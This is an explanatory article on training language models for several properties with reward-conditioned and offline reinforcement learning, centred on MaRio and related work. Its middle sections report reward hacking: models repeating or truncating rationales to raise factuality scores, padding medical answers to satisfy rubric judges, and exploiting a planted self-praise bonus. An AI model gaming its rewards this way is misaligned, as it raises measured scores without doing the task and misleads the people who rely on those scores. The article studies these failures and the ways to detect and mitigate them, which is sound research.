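# Training language models for several properties at once with reward-conditioned and offline reinforcement learning

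## What it means to train a model by asking for high scores

Reward-conditioned training teaches a language model to write text with a wanted property, such as good sense or freedom from insults. A program or a second model gives each text a score. The language model learns from texts labelled with their scores, and users then ask it for a high score. The method comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions without being shown the correct ones. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) applied it to one property at a time, and *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several with a method called MaRio.

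### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model writes that text after a given prompt. In RL terms the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. The prompt is the situation and the whole text is the action. A *reward* is a single number that a function or a second model assigns to the finished text, and it doesn't show which words raised or lowered it.

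The rest of this section uses one small example. One question in the data of Ramnath and colleagues is whether someone in Tokyo could take a taxi to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Suppose a model can give only three explanations for the answer "no", and a panel of readers judges each one. The explanations and numbers are invented.

| Output | Probability | Readers who find it plausible | Readers who find it free of repetition |
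|---|---|---|---|
| A: "The museum is in New York. It is in New York, and New York is not in Tokyo." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B: "The museum is far, far away, and a taxi would be very, very late." | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C: "Tokyo cabs may not leave the city, and the museum moved to Osaka in 1990." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The simplest way to change such a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example outputs. SFT raises log π(y | x), the log-probability that the policy π gives to each example output y after its prompt x. It doesn't use scores, so if most of the examples look like A, the model will keep writing A.

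Standard RL instead adjusts the policy to raise its average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without any other constraint, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. If the reward were freedom from repetition, the model would write C every time. They call this distribution collapse and stress that a perfect reward function would not prevent it.

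The usual remedy is a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)].

Here π₀ is a reference model, often the one that SFT produced, and β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from it. In the example, always writing C scores 0.9 but has a divergence of log 10, about 2.3. At β = 0.5 its penalised score is about −0.25, while the unchanged model scores 0.27. According to *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025), practitioners use the penalty to preserve the model's command of language and to guard against *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured score without improving the property it is meant to measure.

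### Why several properties conflict

None of the three explanations is both plausible and free of repetition, so a model limited to them can't produce one with both properties. Similar tradeoffs occur in real systems. In the toxicity tests of Lu and colleagues, an earlier steering method called GeDi cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 52% to 22%. But it also raised perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to another language model, from about 11 to 60, which is a large loss of fluency.

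*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard terms. One result *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of results that no other result dominates. A, B and C are all on it. If B had scored 0.1 on both properties, A would have dominated it.

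One way to choose among points on the front is to merge the scores into a single number, which is called *scalarisation*. The most common form is a weighted sum, with preference weights that add up to one. At equal weights, A and C each get 0.5 and B gets 0.4. No choice of weights makes B the winner, because B stays at 0.4 while either A or C always gets at least 0.5. Multiplying the two scores instead puts B first, with 0.16 against 0.09 for each of the others. Choosing a formula therefore means deciding how much a lopsided result is worth.

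Because a language model picks its outputs at random, it can follow a policy that writes A half the time and C half the time. This policy averages 0.5 on both properties, which beats B. Someone who cares only about averages over many texts should take the mixture, but a reader who gets one explanation receives either a repetitive one or a false one, and may well prefer B. Hayes and colleagues treat these as two different objectives, depending on whether the formula applies to the average scores or to each single outcome. They also object to fixing the formula before training, because engineers then have to guess other people's preferences and train again when those preferences change.

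### Label, imitate, request

Reward-conditioned training can learn from bad examples. Text A, though a poor example of varied prose, is a good example of repetitive prose. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) makes the general point that actions that led to a mediocre result are ideal training examples for a policy meant to get a mediocre result. Training can therefore use every example, as long as each is labeled accurately.

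The method first collects outputs and scores them. It then adds each output's score to the model's input, for instance as a special symbol (a *reward token*), and trains the model by ordinary imitation to maximize log π(y | x, s), the log-probability of output y given input x and score s. When the model is in use, the method supplies the symbol for a high score.

Part of this was already familiar in text generation. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text with "control codes" in front. Most codes named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum or Amazon reviews. The training loss was the usual one, with the code as an extra input. For reviews, the user could also specify the star rating, in effect asking for a score.

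The RL version appeared in the same year. Conventional methods predict rewards from actions, but Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed taking the desired reward as an input and producing actions. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built working agents this way in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They quote an older verdict on turning RL into supervised learning, "In general, there is no way to do this", since rewards indicate how good an action was but not which action was best. They got around this by training the agent to follow commands of the form "get this much reward in this many steps" instead of maximising reward. When there are few enough situations, the agent can choose actions by counting how often each first action occurred in past stretches of experience that began in the same state and earned the requested total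 in the requested time. When there are too many cases to list, a neural network replaces the counting, and it can also respond to commands that never occurred in past experience.

Kumar and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm, though they reported a significant gap between it and the best RL methods of the time. Two years later, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the architecture behind language models. Its network reads the desired future reward, the state and the action for each time step, and predicts the actions. During use, the program lowers the target by each reward the agent receives. On several tasks, the reward the agent obtained followed the requested reward almost exactly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now devotes a chapter to the Decision Transformer and its descendants.

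"Reward-conditioned" can mean two things. In Quark and its relatives, the reward function stays fixed and the input specifies how high a score to aim for. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) instead conditions the agent on which reward function applies, and recomputes the rewards for old experience under variants of that function.

### What such a model learns

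Bayes' rule gives the answer exactly, for the ideal case of unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit it. Let π₀(y) be the probability of output y in the training data for some prompt, and P(s | y) the probability that y receives score s. The pair then occurs with probability π₀(y) · P(s | y). Imitating only the outputs with label s means learning how those outputs are distributed:

π(y | s) = π₀(y) · P(s | y) / P(s), where P(s) = Σ π₀(y) · P(s | y).

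That is the output's original probability times its chance of getting the requested score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for sequences of actions.

Now take the three explanations, label each sampled text with the verdict of one randomly chosen reader, and ask for "free of repetition":

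- A: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which becomes 22%
- B: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which becomes 44%
- C: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which becomes 33%

The divisor is the total, 0.27. B is now the most likely choice because C, though much more likely to satisfy the request, was rare to begin with. Asking for a high score does not guarantee one. The request succeeds only half the time (0.22 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.9 = 0.5), up from 27%. The average plausibility has fallen from 0.67 to 0.41 because the request did not include plausibility.

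Asking for both properties helps only slightly. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that both are yes is 0.09 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.09 for C. The model then writes A 49% of the time, B 43% and C 8%, and the rate at which both verdicts are yes rises from 11% to 12%. The gain is small because conditioning can only redistribute probability among texts the model might already write, and here none of them scores well on both properties.

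RL with a KL penalty has a solution of the same form. Korbak and colleagues show that its best policy is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), again rescaled, where r(y) is the reward. If the reward is log P(s | y) and β is 1, this is the conditioned model. RL can also use a lower β, which moves the policy further towards high reward. With readers' approval as the reward and β = 0.1, the policy writes C 98% of the time, whereas the labels in the data limit how far a conditioned model can move. Kumar and colleagues connect the two methods by splitting the penalised problem into two parts. The model learns by imitation what outputs with each score look like, and a separate rule shifts the requests towards higher scores.

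Many scoring programs always give the same text the same score, so P(s | y) is either 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to a filter. If B and C counted as high and A did not, the model would write B 75% of the time and C 25%. Deleting the low-scoring texts and running SFT on the rest would give the same result, which raises the question of what the labels add.

Training on all the data and then asking for a high score has no advantage over imitating only the high-scoring examples if data is unlimited. When data is limited, the low-scoring examples can still teach the network a good deal that carries over to the high-scoring ones. Chen and colleagues compared the first method, which they call the Decision Transformer, with plain imitation of the best 10% of the data. On simulated robots, with plenty of data, the two scored about the same on average (56.1 for the Decision Transformer and 56.7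 for imitation). On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available recordings, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 and imitation scored 28.5, on a scale where a professional player gets 100. That gap is far larger than the spread between training runs.

The evidence from text supports the same conclusion, but less consistently. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models from scratch with a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code. When prompted with the "good" marker, the model had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Training with markers reduced toxicity and leaks of personal information more than filtering the training data did, but filtering did better on code style.

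### Offline, off-policy and online

Three terms describe where the training examples come from. In *online* RL, the current policy keeps producing new outputs and learns from them. *Off-policy* learning can use outputs from any other policy, including earlier versions of the same model. *Offline* learning uses only a fixed dataset. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the last two are easy to confuse because off-policy algorithms often keep collecting data while they train. The older term "batch RL" is no clearer, according to the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), because some authors use it for methods that collect data in rounds.

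The Decision Transformer was trained offline, on fixed recordings of other agents' behaviour. Upside-down RL and reward-conditioned policies used a loop in which the agent acted with a high reward as its target, labelled the result with the reward it received, and added that to its data. The offline setting does not permit such a loop, as Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) point out in *RvS*. Lu and colleagues call Quark "online, off-policy". It is online because the model keeps sampling new text, and off-policy because texts from earlier versions of the model stay in the data pool.

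In the example, ten texts sampled from the original model have a 35% chance of not including C. Suppose a second round of the loop trains only on new texts sampled from the conditioned model, which writes C a third of the time. The same request then produces C 60% of the time and succeeds in 69% of cases instead of 50%.

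## Turning each desired property into a score, and testing the score

In the museum example, a panel of readers judged every explanation. Real training needs scores for many thousands of outputs, including ones the model writes during training, so programs and other models usually assign them. Ramnath and colleagues needed such scores for a small language model, with 0.7 billion parameters, that writes a *rationale*, a short free-text explanation, before answering each multiple-choice question. They wanted the model to answer correctly and to write rationales that make sense, avoid repetition and support the correct answer.

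### MaRio's four scores

In the formulas below, Q is the question, R the rationale, O the correct answer and Ô the model's own answer.

| Property | Formula | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | VERA(R) | 0 to 1 |
| Consistency | P(O given Q and R) − P(O given Q) | −1 to 1 |
| Diversity | product over n = 2, 3, 4 of (unique n-grams in R / total n-grams in R) | 0 to 1 |
| Task correctness | 1 if Ô = O, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 |

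VERA is a language model that estimates whether a commonsense statement is true. It has 11 billion parameters, about sixteen times as many as the model it helps to train. Its input is the rationale without the question, so a true statement about the wrong subject can score well.

Consistency requires two more models. One predicts the answer from the question alone, and the other from the question and the rationale. Suppose the question-only model gives "no" a probability of 0.60 for the taxi question. If the other model raises that to 0.95 after a rationale that places the museum in New York, consistency is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If the rationale instead places the museum in Tokyo and the probability drops to 0.20, consistency is −0.40. The starting probability also limits the score. When the question-only model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97, consistency can't exceed 0.03, even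 with a perfect rationale, so a low score may just mean that the question was easy.

Diversity counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive words. One rationale from a failed experiment, covered below, reads "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." It has 12 words and therefore 11 two-word runs, of which 6 are different. It also has 6 different runs among its 10 three-word runs and 6 among its 9 four-word runs:

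6/11 × 6/10 × 6/9 ≈ 0.22

"The snow leopard is a cat, and most cats can swim" repeats no pair of consecutive words, so it scores 1. Ordinary repetition lowers the score only slightly. An 18-word rationale in which "the bicycle" is the only repeated pair scores 16/17, or 0.94.

Before MaRio training, the model already averaged between 0.95 and 1.00 on this score across the five question sets, so there was little room to improve the average. The score was more useful against occasional breakdowns, such as one in which the model answered a question about navigation by listing "compass" dozens of times.

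Task correctness depends only on the final answer. A nonsensical rationale followed by a lucky guess scores 1.

### What diversity and consistency leave out

"Diversity" can mean variety within one output or variety among many outputs to the same prompt. MaRio measures only variety within one output, so a model that always gives the same clean sentence about snow leopards gets a perfect score every time. To measure variety among outputs, one could pool the n-grams of several outputs before applying the formula. Two identical copies of the clean sentence would then score 1/8, because each of the three fractions would be halved.

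Ramnath and colleagues had little need for this second kind of variety because their finished model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives one output per prompt. Variety among outputs matters more when a user wants several ideas, and some online training methods reward it directly.

Consistency also differs from *faithfulness*, which means that a rationale reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Suppose the model writes that the museum is in New York and then answers "yes". The rationale supports the correct answer, "no", so its consistency is high, but it can't be the model's reason for answering "yes". When the model is wrong, the two goals conflict, because a faithful rationale would lay out the mistaken reasoning and get a low consistency score.

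Ramnath and colleagues chose to compare rationales with the correct answer because misleading rationales don't help users. They mention two existing measures, REV and LAS, that use the model's own answer instead. A good score on these measures would not prove that a rationale describes the model's reasoning, because a reader may be able to guess the answer from a rationale the model didn't use to produce it.

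### The factuality experiment

One of the five question sets, StrategyQA, often requires historical or other factual knowledge, which a commonsense score like VERA doesn't cover well. Ramnath and colleagues therefore experimented with a factuality score. They first tried LOREN, a fact-checking system, but every score required a call to a web service, which was too slow for a method that keeps generating and scoring new text. They settled for a weaker score, in which they asked FLAN-T5-XXL, a larger language model, whether the rationale was factually correct and used the probability of "yes".

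Training on this score alone led to repetition. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the model wrote the doubled sentence that scores 0.22 on diversity. When the researchers then trained on factuality and diversity together, the model began to write incomplete rationales. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to experience hypothermia, it defined hypothermia as a condition in which the body can't produce enough heat and stopped without mentioning Venus.

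An example with invented numbers shows why these were the easiest ways to raise the scores. Suppose the factuality score is the chance that everything in the rationale is true. The model has a 95% chance of being right that a snow leopard is a cat and a 90% chance of being right about any further claim.

| Rationale | Factuality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." | 0.95 | 0.22 |
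| "The snow leopard is a cat." | 0.95 | 1 |
| "The snow leopard is a cat. Most cats can swim." | 0.86 | 1 |

If only factuality counts, adding a new claim lowers the score but repeating one doesn't. Repetition also lets the model match the length of its training examples, which may be why it repeated itself instead of stopping early. Once diversity counts too, the easiest way to fix the repetition is to delete the second sentence. The fragment then dominates both other rationales, including the only one that addresses the question. Neither factuality nor diversity measures whether the rationale leads to an answer. MaRio's consistency score does, and the fragment would probably do badly on it.

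The evidence for these failures is a set of examples, with no count of how often each occurred. Ramnath and colleagues found similar repetition in FLAN-T5-XL, a larger model they had not trained on either score. The factuality score may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency to repeat, which would fit the earlier result that conditioning only redistributes probability.

### A better fact-checker, and the same problem

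A more accurate factuality score does not remove the difficulty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against web search results. By running many steps in parallel, they cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough for training. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with online RL on combinations of three scores:

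- accuracy, the share of claims that are true
- detail, which grows with the number of true claims
- relevance, a bonus when a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model

The table's last column gives the share of comparisons in which a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Scores used in training | Claims that are true | True claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
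|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The researchers wanted the detail score to prevent short, safe answers. Adding it improved both factual measures, but partly because the model included true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes is in an early experiment, the model identified him as an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law.

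The relevance score helped, but only while the weight on detail stayed low. Apart from a small smoothing term, the full reward is

accuracy + λ · log(1 + true claims) + μ · (1 if the judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0),

with μ = 0.1. Compare the run without a detail score to the run with a high weight on it. Going from 29.0 to 44.2 true claims raises the logarithm by 0.41, which is worth 0.041 when λ is 0.1. The accompanying falls in accuracy and preference cost only about 0.011 and 0.009. When λ is 0.01, the same extra claims earn just 0.004 and are no longer worth the cost. This is only a rough estimate, because a smaller model did the judging during training.

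### Longer lists of criteria

Many recent systems combine far more than three scores. In *rubric-based* RL, a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward is usually a weighted share of the criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can fail. The judge may apply the criteria wrongly, or the criteria may leave out something important.

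To measure the judge's errors, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge, then had three stronger models from different companies review the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three reviewers rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or giving credit for a point that the answer never stated.

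Better judging did not make up for gaps in the criteria. After medical training with the strong judge, the three reviewers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is much easier to list what an answer should include than every way it could go wrong. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that models typically respond by padding their answers with filler to meet completeness criteria.

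*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared the usual rubric score with a second score, based on criteria that physicians had written and that were not used in training. Ordinary training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of this decline to computing the rubric score as a weighted sum, which lets a model that misses the one urgent decision in a medical case regain the points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water.

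The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined them. When they sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the physicians' score was 34.9. When the judge read the whole list and gave one overall grade, it was 36.7. Other remedies helped much less, with shorter answers (by 42%) scoring 27.1 and changed weights scoring 25.3. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it stopped the model from learning.

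Grouping works like the product rule in the museum example, since a single zero makes the whole group zero. Still, none of these versions came close to the untrained model's score of 54.1. The damage also depends on the task. In creative writing, ordinary addition improved the score on held-out criteria by 16 points.

Another approach is to measure the missing property directly. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added a precision score, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. They combined it with rubric coverage using the harmonic mean, 2PC/(P + C), where P is precision and C is coverage. An answer with precision 0.9 and coverage 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

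After ordinary rubric training on medical questions, the model's answers were nearly four times as long, and a strong judge model preferred them to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. With the new reward, it preferred the trained model's answers 68.0% of the time. Adding "necessary" and "factually correct" to the rubric had almost no effect, and the rate was only 4.3%. When a judge instead checked those two qualities sentence by sentence, and the result was combined with coverage using a harmonic mean, the rate was 44.0%.

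The harmonic mean was only partly responsible for this. When Ryu and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, precision rose slightly, from 53.2% to 55.3%, but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. The sentence-level check and its large weight seem to have controlled the padding. The harmonic mean mainly kept coverage from dropping.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes more generally that reward hacking often arises when developers reduce a complex goal to a single number. MaRio avoids this by giving each property its own label, but the factuality experiment still failed because neither of its two labels covered completeness.

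Developers can also penalise known shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) used a composite reward for medical questions that penalised giving the answer directly and breaking the required structure. This reduced both shortcuts in two 3-billion-parameter models while their accuracy stayed good. For unanticipated shortcuts, *RubricArmor* (2026) lists several defences, including using several reward models together and randomly dropping some criteria at each training step. Its own method repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

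### Checking the scores

Editing a model's answers and scoring them again can reveal some problems before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The same test would have exposed the weakness in MaRio's factuality experiment. Cutting a good rationale down to its first sentence would have left its diversity score as high as before and probably raised its factuality score.

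During training, someone should read samples and compare early ones with late ones. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. An AI agent that compared samples from different points in training detected all six cases. Monitors that looked at each step on its own missed three of them, probably because a single self-congratulatory answer can look harmless.

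Reading a model's outputs also catches errors that remain after training. Ramnath and colleagues show a MaRio rationale, written for a question with astronomy among its options, that says cilia, the "tiny hairs on the surface of the skin", can be used to navigate.

An evaluation also needs at least one measure that was not a training reward. Lu and colleagues trained Quark on a toxicity score and also tracked perplexity and the share of distinct n-grams. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.85 to 0.80, a small loss of diversity that the toxicity score doesn't measure. Their automatic toxicity results are less independent, because they come from the same service that supplied the reward. As an outside check, human raters compared Quark's text with the original model's and found it less toxic in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

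Human comparison is especially important for MaRio because the four automatic measures used to evaluate it were also its training rewards. For each question, three annotators compared MaRio's rationale with one from a rival model, and the majority decided. Annotators in such comparisons shouldn't know which model wrote which text. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, MaRio's automatic scores were only slightly different from those of a simpler method that trains only on rationales leading to correct answers. But the annotators preferred MaRio's rationales on 70% of questions and the simpler method's on 23%.

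A second judge model is cheaper than human annotators but doesn't reliably replace them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used two judge models to compare a model's science answers from before and after rubric training. One judge preferred the answer from before training in about 1% of pairs, and the other did in about 90%.

Finally, results need to report each property separately, because an average can hide a decline in one of them. Ramnath and colleagues put all four MaRio scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and average them. On QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physical relationships, training on plausibility alone gave the best average, 78.7 compared with MaRio's 78.4. But it lowered diversity from 0.95 to 0.93, while MaRio raised it to 0.97. The rescaling also gives some properties more influence than others. Consistency runs from −1 to 1, so a gain of 0.1 adds 1.25 points to the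 average, while the same gain in plausibility adds 2.5.

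## Getting the first training data from a larger teacher model

Conditioning only redistributes probability among texts that a model might already write, so the training loop can't start from a model that never produces a usable rationale. A model that very rarely produces one is hardly better. Suppose it writes a usable rationale once in 10,000 attempts, and each round of the loop samples one rationale for each of 2,000 questions. The round has an 18% chance of producing at least one usable rationale. If the model succeeded once in five attempts, the round would produce about 400.

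Ramnath and colleagues note that earlier work had found human-quality rationales only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Their student model, T5-Large, has 0.7 billion. They took its first training examples from GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), which has 175 billion.

### How MaRio uses its teacher

Ramnath and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with a few worked examples, such as whether a pear would sink in water, followed by a training question. They sampled five rationales per question, each with an answer, at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls randomness, so at 1 the model samples from its own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable token. The researchers kept only the rationales that led to the correct answer. For the taxi question, one of these was that the museum is in New York City, which is more than 6,000 miles from Tokyo.

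These examples are *silver data*, a machine-written substitute for human-written "gold" rationales. MaRio uses them in three places:

- They train the SFT model, a copy of T5-Large that learns to write a rationale and then an answer.
- The SFT model becomes the reference model for the KL penalty.
- They form the initial data pool, where the reward functions score them like any other output.

MaRio's training starts from the original T5-Large, not the SFT model, so the teacher influences it through the pool and the penalty. SFT treats every kept rationale as equally good, but in the pool an implausible rationale gets a low plausibility label even if its answer is correct.

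### How close the student comes

Imitation gives the student a format, fluent wording and some facts. Reward training then raises the probability of the better outputs among those the student can write. The table compares the trained student with GPT-3, using the better of two versions of MaRio for each question set. The average covers all four scores.

| Question set | Accuracy, MaRio / GPT-3 | Plausibility, MaRio / GPT-3 | Average, MaRio / GPT-3 |
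|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRel | 79.9 / 83.3 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 78.35 / 79.46 |
| StrategyQA | 65.1 / 69.0 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 63.27 / 72.13 |
| NumerSense | 55.3 / 74.4 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 69.95 / 80.84 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.1 / 85.9 | 0.55 / 0.74 | 68.64 / 80.36 |
| QASC | 60.2 / 80.2 | 0.47 / 0.75 | 66.41 / 80.31 |

The near tie on QuaRel is likely because its questions supply most of the facts. In one, Jim stops cycling after fifteen minutes while Joe keeps riding, and the model has to work out who went farther. StrategyQA requires the model to know things like where a museum is, and a small model can store far fewer such facts. MaRio matches or beats GPT-3 on all five datasets in diversity, which requires no knowledge. Reward training closed 72% of the gap in average score between the SFT model and GPT-3 on QuaRel, but only 12% on QASC.

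Ramnath and colleagues write that their results are "very much dependent on the initially available data". The strength of this dependence is unknown because they did not run the loop without GPT-3's rationales, with fewer of them, or with rationales from another teacher.

The closest comparison to MaRio is FLAN-T5-L, a model of the same size that had general instruction training and was given a few worked examples in its prompt. On StrategyQA, FLAN-T5-L's rationales were more plausible than MaRio's (0.49 against 0.39) but more repetitive, and its accuracy was much lower (54.6% against 65.1%). On QuaRel, MaRio's rationales were more plausible (0.77 against 0.60). The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the teacher's contribution, but it suggests that model size alone doesn't explain the low plausibility of MaRio's rationales on StrategyQA.

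### What the correct-answer filter lets through

A rationale can be wrong and still lead to the right answer, especially when there are only two possible answers. For a rough estimate, suppose sound reasoning always gives the correct answer and faulty reasoning amounts to a blind guess. GPT-3 answered 69% of the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA correctly. Out of 100 rationales, 38 would then be sound and 62 would be guesses, half of them correct. The filter would keep 69 rationales, of which 31, or 45%, would be faulty. On QASC, which has eight options per question and where GPT-3 scored 80%, only about 4% of the kept rationales would be faulty by the same calculation. Real mistakes are not blind guesses, but the filter is much weaker on yes-or-no questions.

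Some rationales that pass are true but explain very little. For a question about what kind of energy the sun provides, the correct option is "reusable", and GPT-3's rationale is that the energy is "renewable and reusable".

Ramnath and colleagues also tried filtering the student's own outputs for correct answers, without reward tokens. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 57.6% to 61.6%, but plausibility rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. On QASC, plausibility fell from 0.44 to 0.39.

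MaRio's other scores can catch some of what the filter misses. But if GPT-3 generates a false claim that the plausibility model rates as plausible, the claim gets a high label and training reinforces it.

Filtering still helps. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compared students that imitated only successful teacher outputs with students that imitated all of them. Filtering raised the share of the teachers' improvement that the students recovered by 6.5 percentage points in one setting and 7.0 in another. These gains were in task performance, so they don't show whether the reasoning was sound.

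### From copying text to grading it

Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is a form of *distillation*. In the classical version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible label. A later version, which MaRio uses in its first stage, needs only text the teacher has written.

*Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (Shridhar, Stolfo and Sachan, 2022) applied distillation to step-by-step reasoning, training one small model to split a problem into subproblems and another to solve them. In some cases, GPT-2 Large trained this way outperformed a version of GPT-3 ten times its size. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) trained students of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The six researchers, four of whom also worked on MaRio, found that sampling many chains of reasoning per question was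 essential. Human judges rated the students' reasoning as comparable to the teacher's. MaRio's automatic scores are less favourable to its student on most of its question sets.

All of these students learn from text that another model wrote. When a student writes on its own, an early mistake can lead it into a situation that no training text covers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a worst-case result in which, with an error rate of ε per step, the total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT². By that bound, a chain of reasoning 100 times as long as one of MaRio's rationales could accumulate 10,000 times as much error.

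*On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the text and the teacher grade it. The teacher model computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens, and the training signal for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token).

Suppose the student writes that the museum is in Tokyo, so the answer is yes. If the student gave "Tokyo" a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.003, the signal is log 0.01, or about −4.6. The word "yes" gets almost no penalty, because it follows from the earlier mistake. *On-Policy Distillation*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a real case in which a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The teacher penalised the words that began the wrong approach but not the wrong final answer, a distinction that a single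 reward for the whole text can't make.

On-policy distillation can also require much less computation than RL. Thinking Machines cites the Qwen3 team's results on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison assumes that a stronger teacher is already available.

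On-policy distillation still needs a starting point, because the teacher can only score text the student generates. Averaged over the student's texts, the training signal minimises the *reverse* KL divergence, KL(π_student, π_teacher), whereas imitating the teacher's texts minimises the *forward* divergence, KL(π_teacher, π_student).

Suppose the teacher explains the taxi answer by the museum's location half the time and by the length of the trip the other half, while the student mentions the trip only once in 1,000 texts. The forward KL is 2.8 and the reverse KL is 0.69. If the student's rate drops to one in a million, the forward KL rises to 6.2 but the reverse KL stays at 0.69. Reverse KL is barely affected by a good explanation that the student never tries, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also points out. In its experiments, Thinking Machines first trained the student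 to imitate written solutions to 400,000 prompts.

For the same reason, the student may settle on just one of the teacher's several good answers. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes outputs less varied and gives an unstable signal where the teacher is uncertain. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher may give poor guidance once the student's text has gone wrong.

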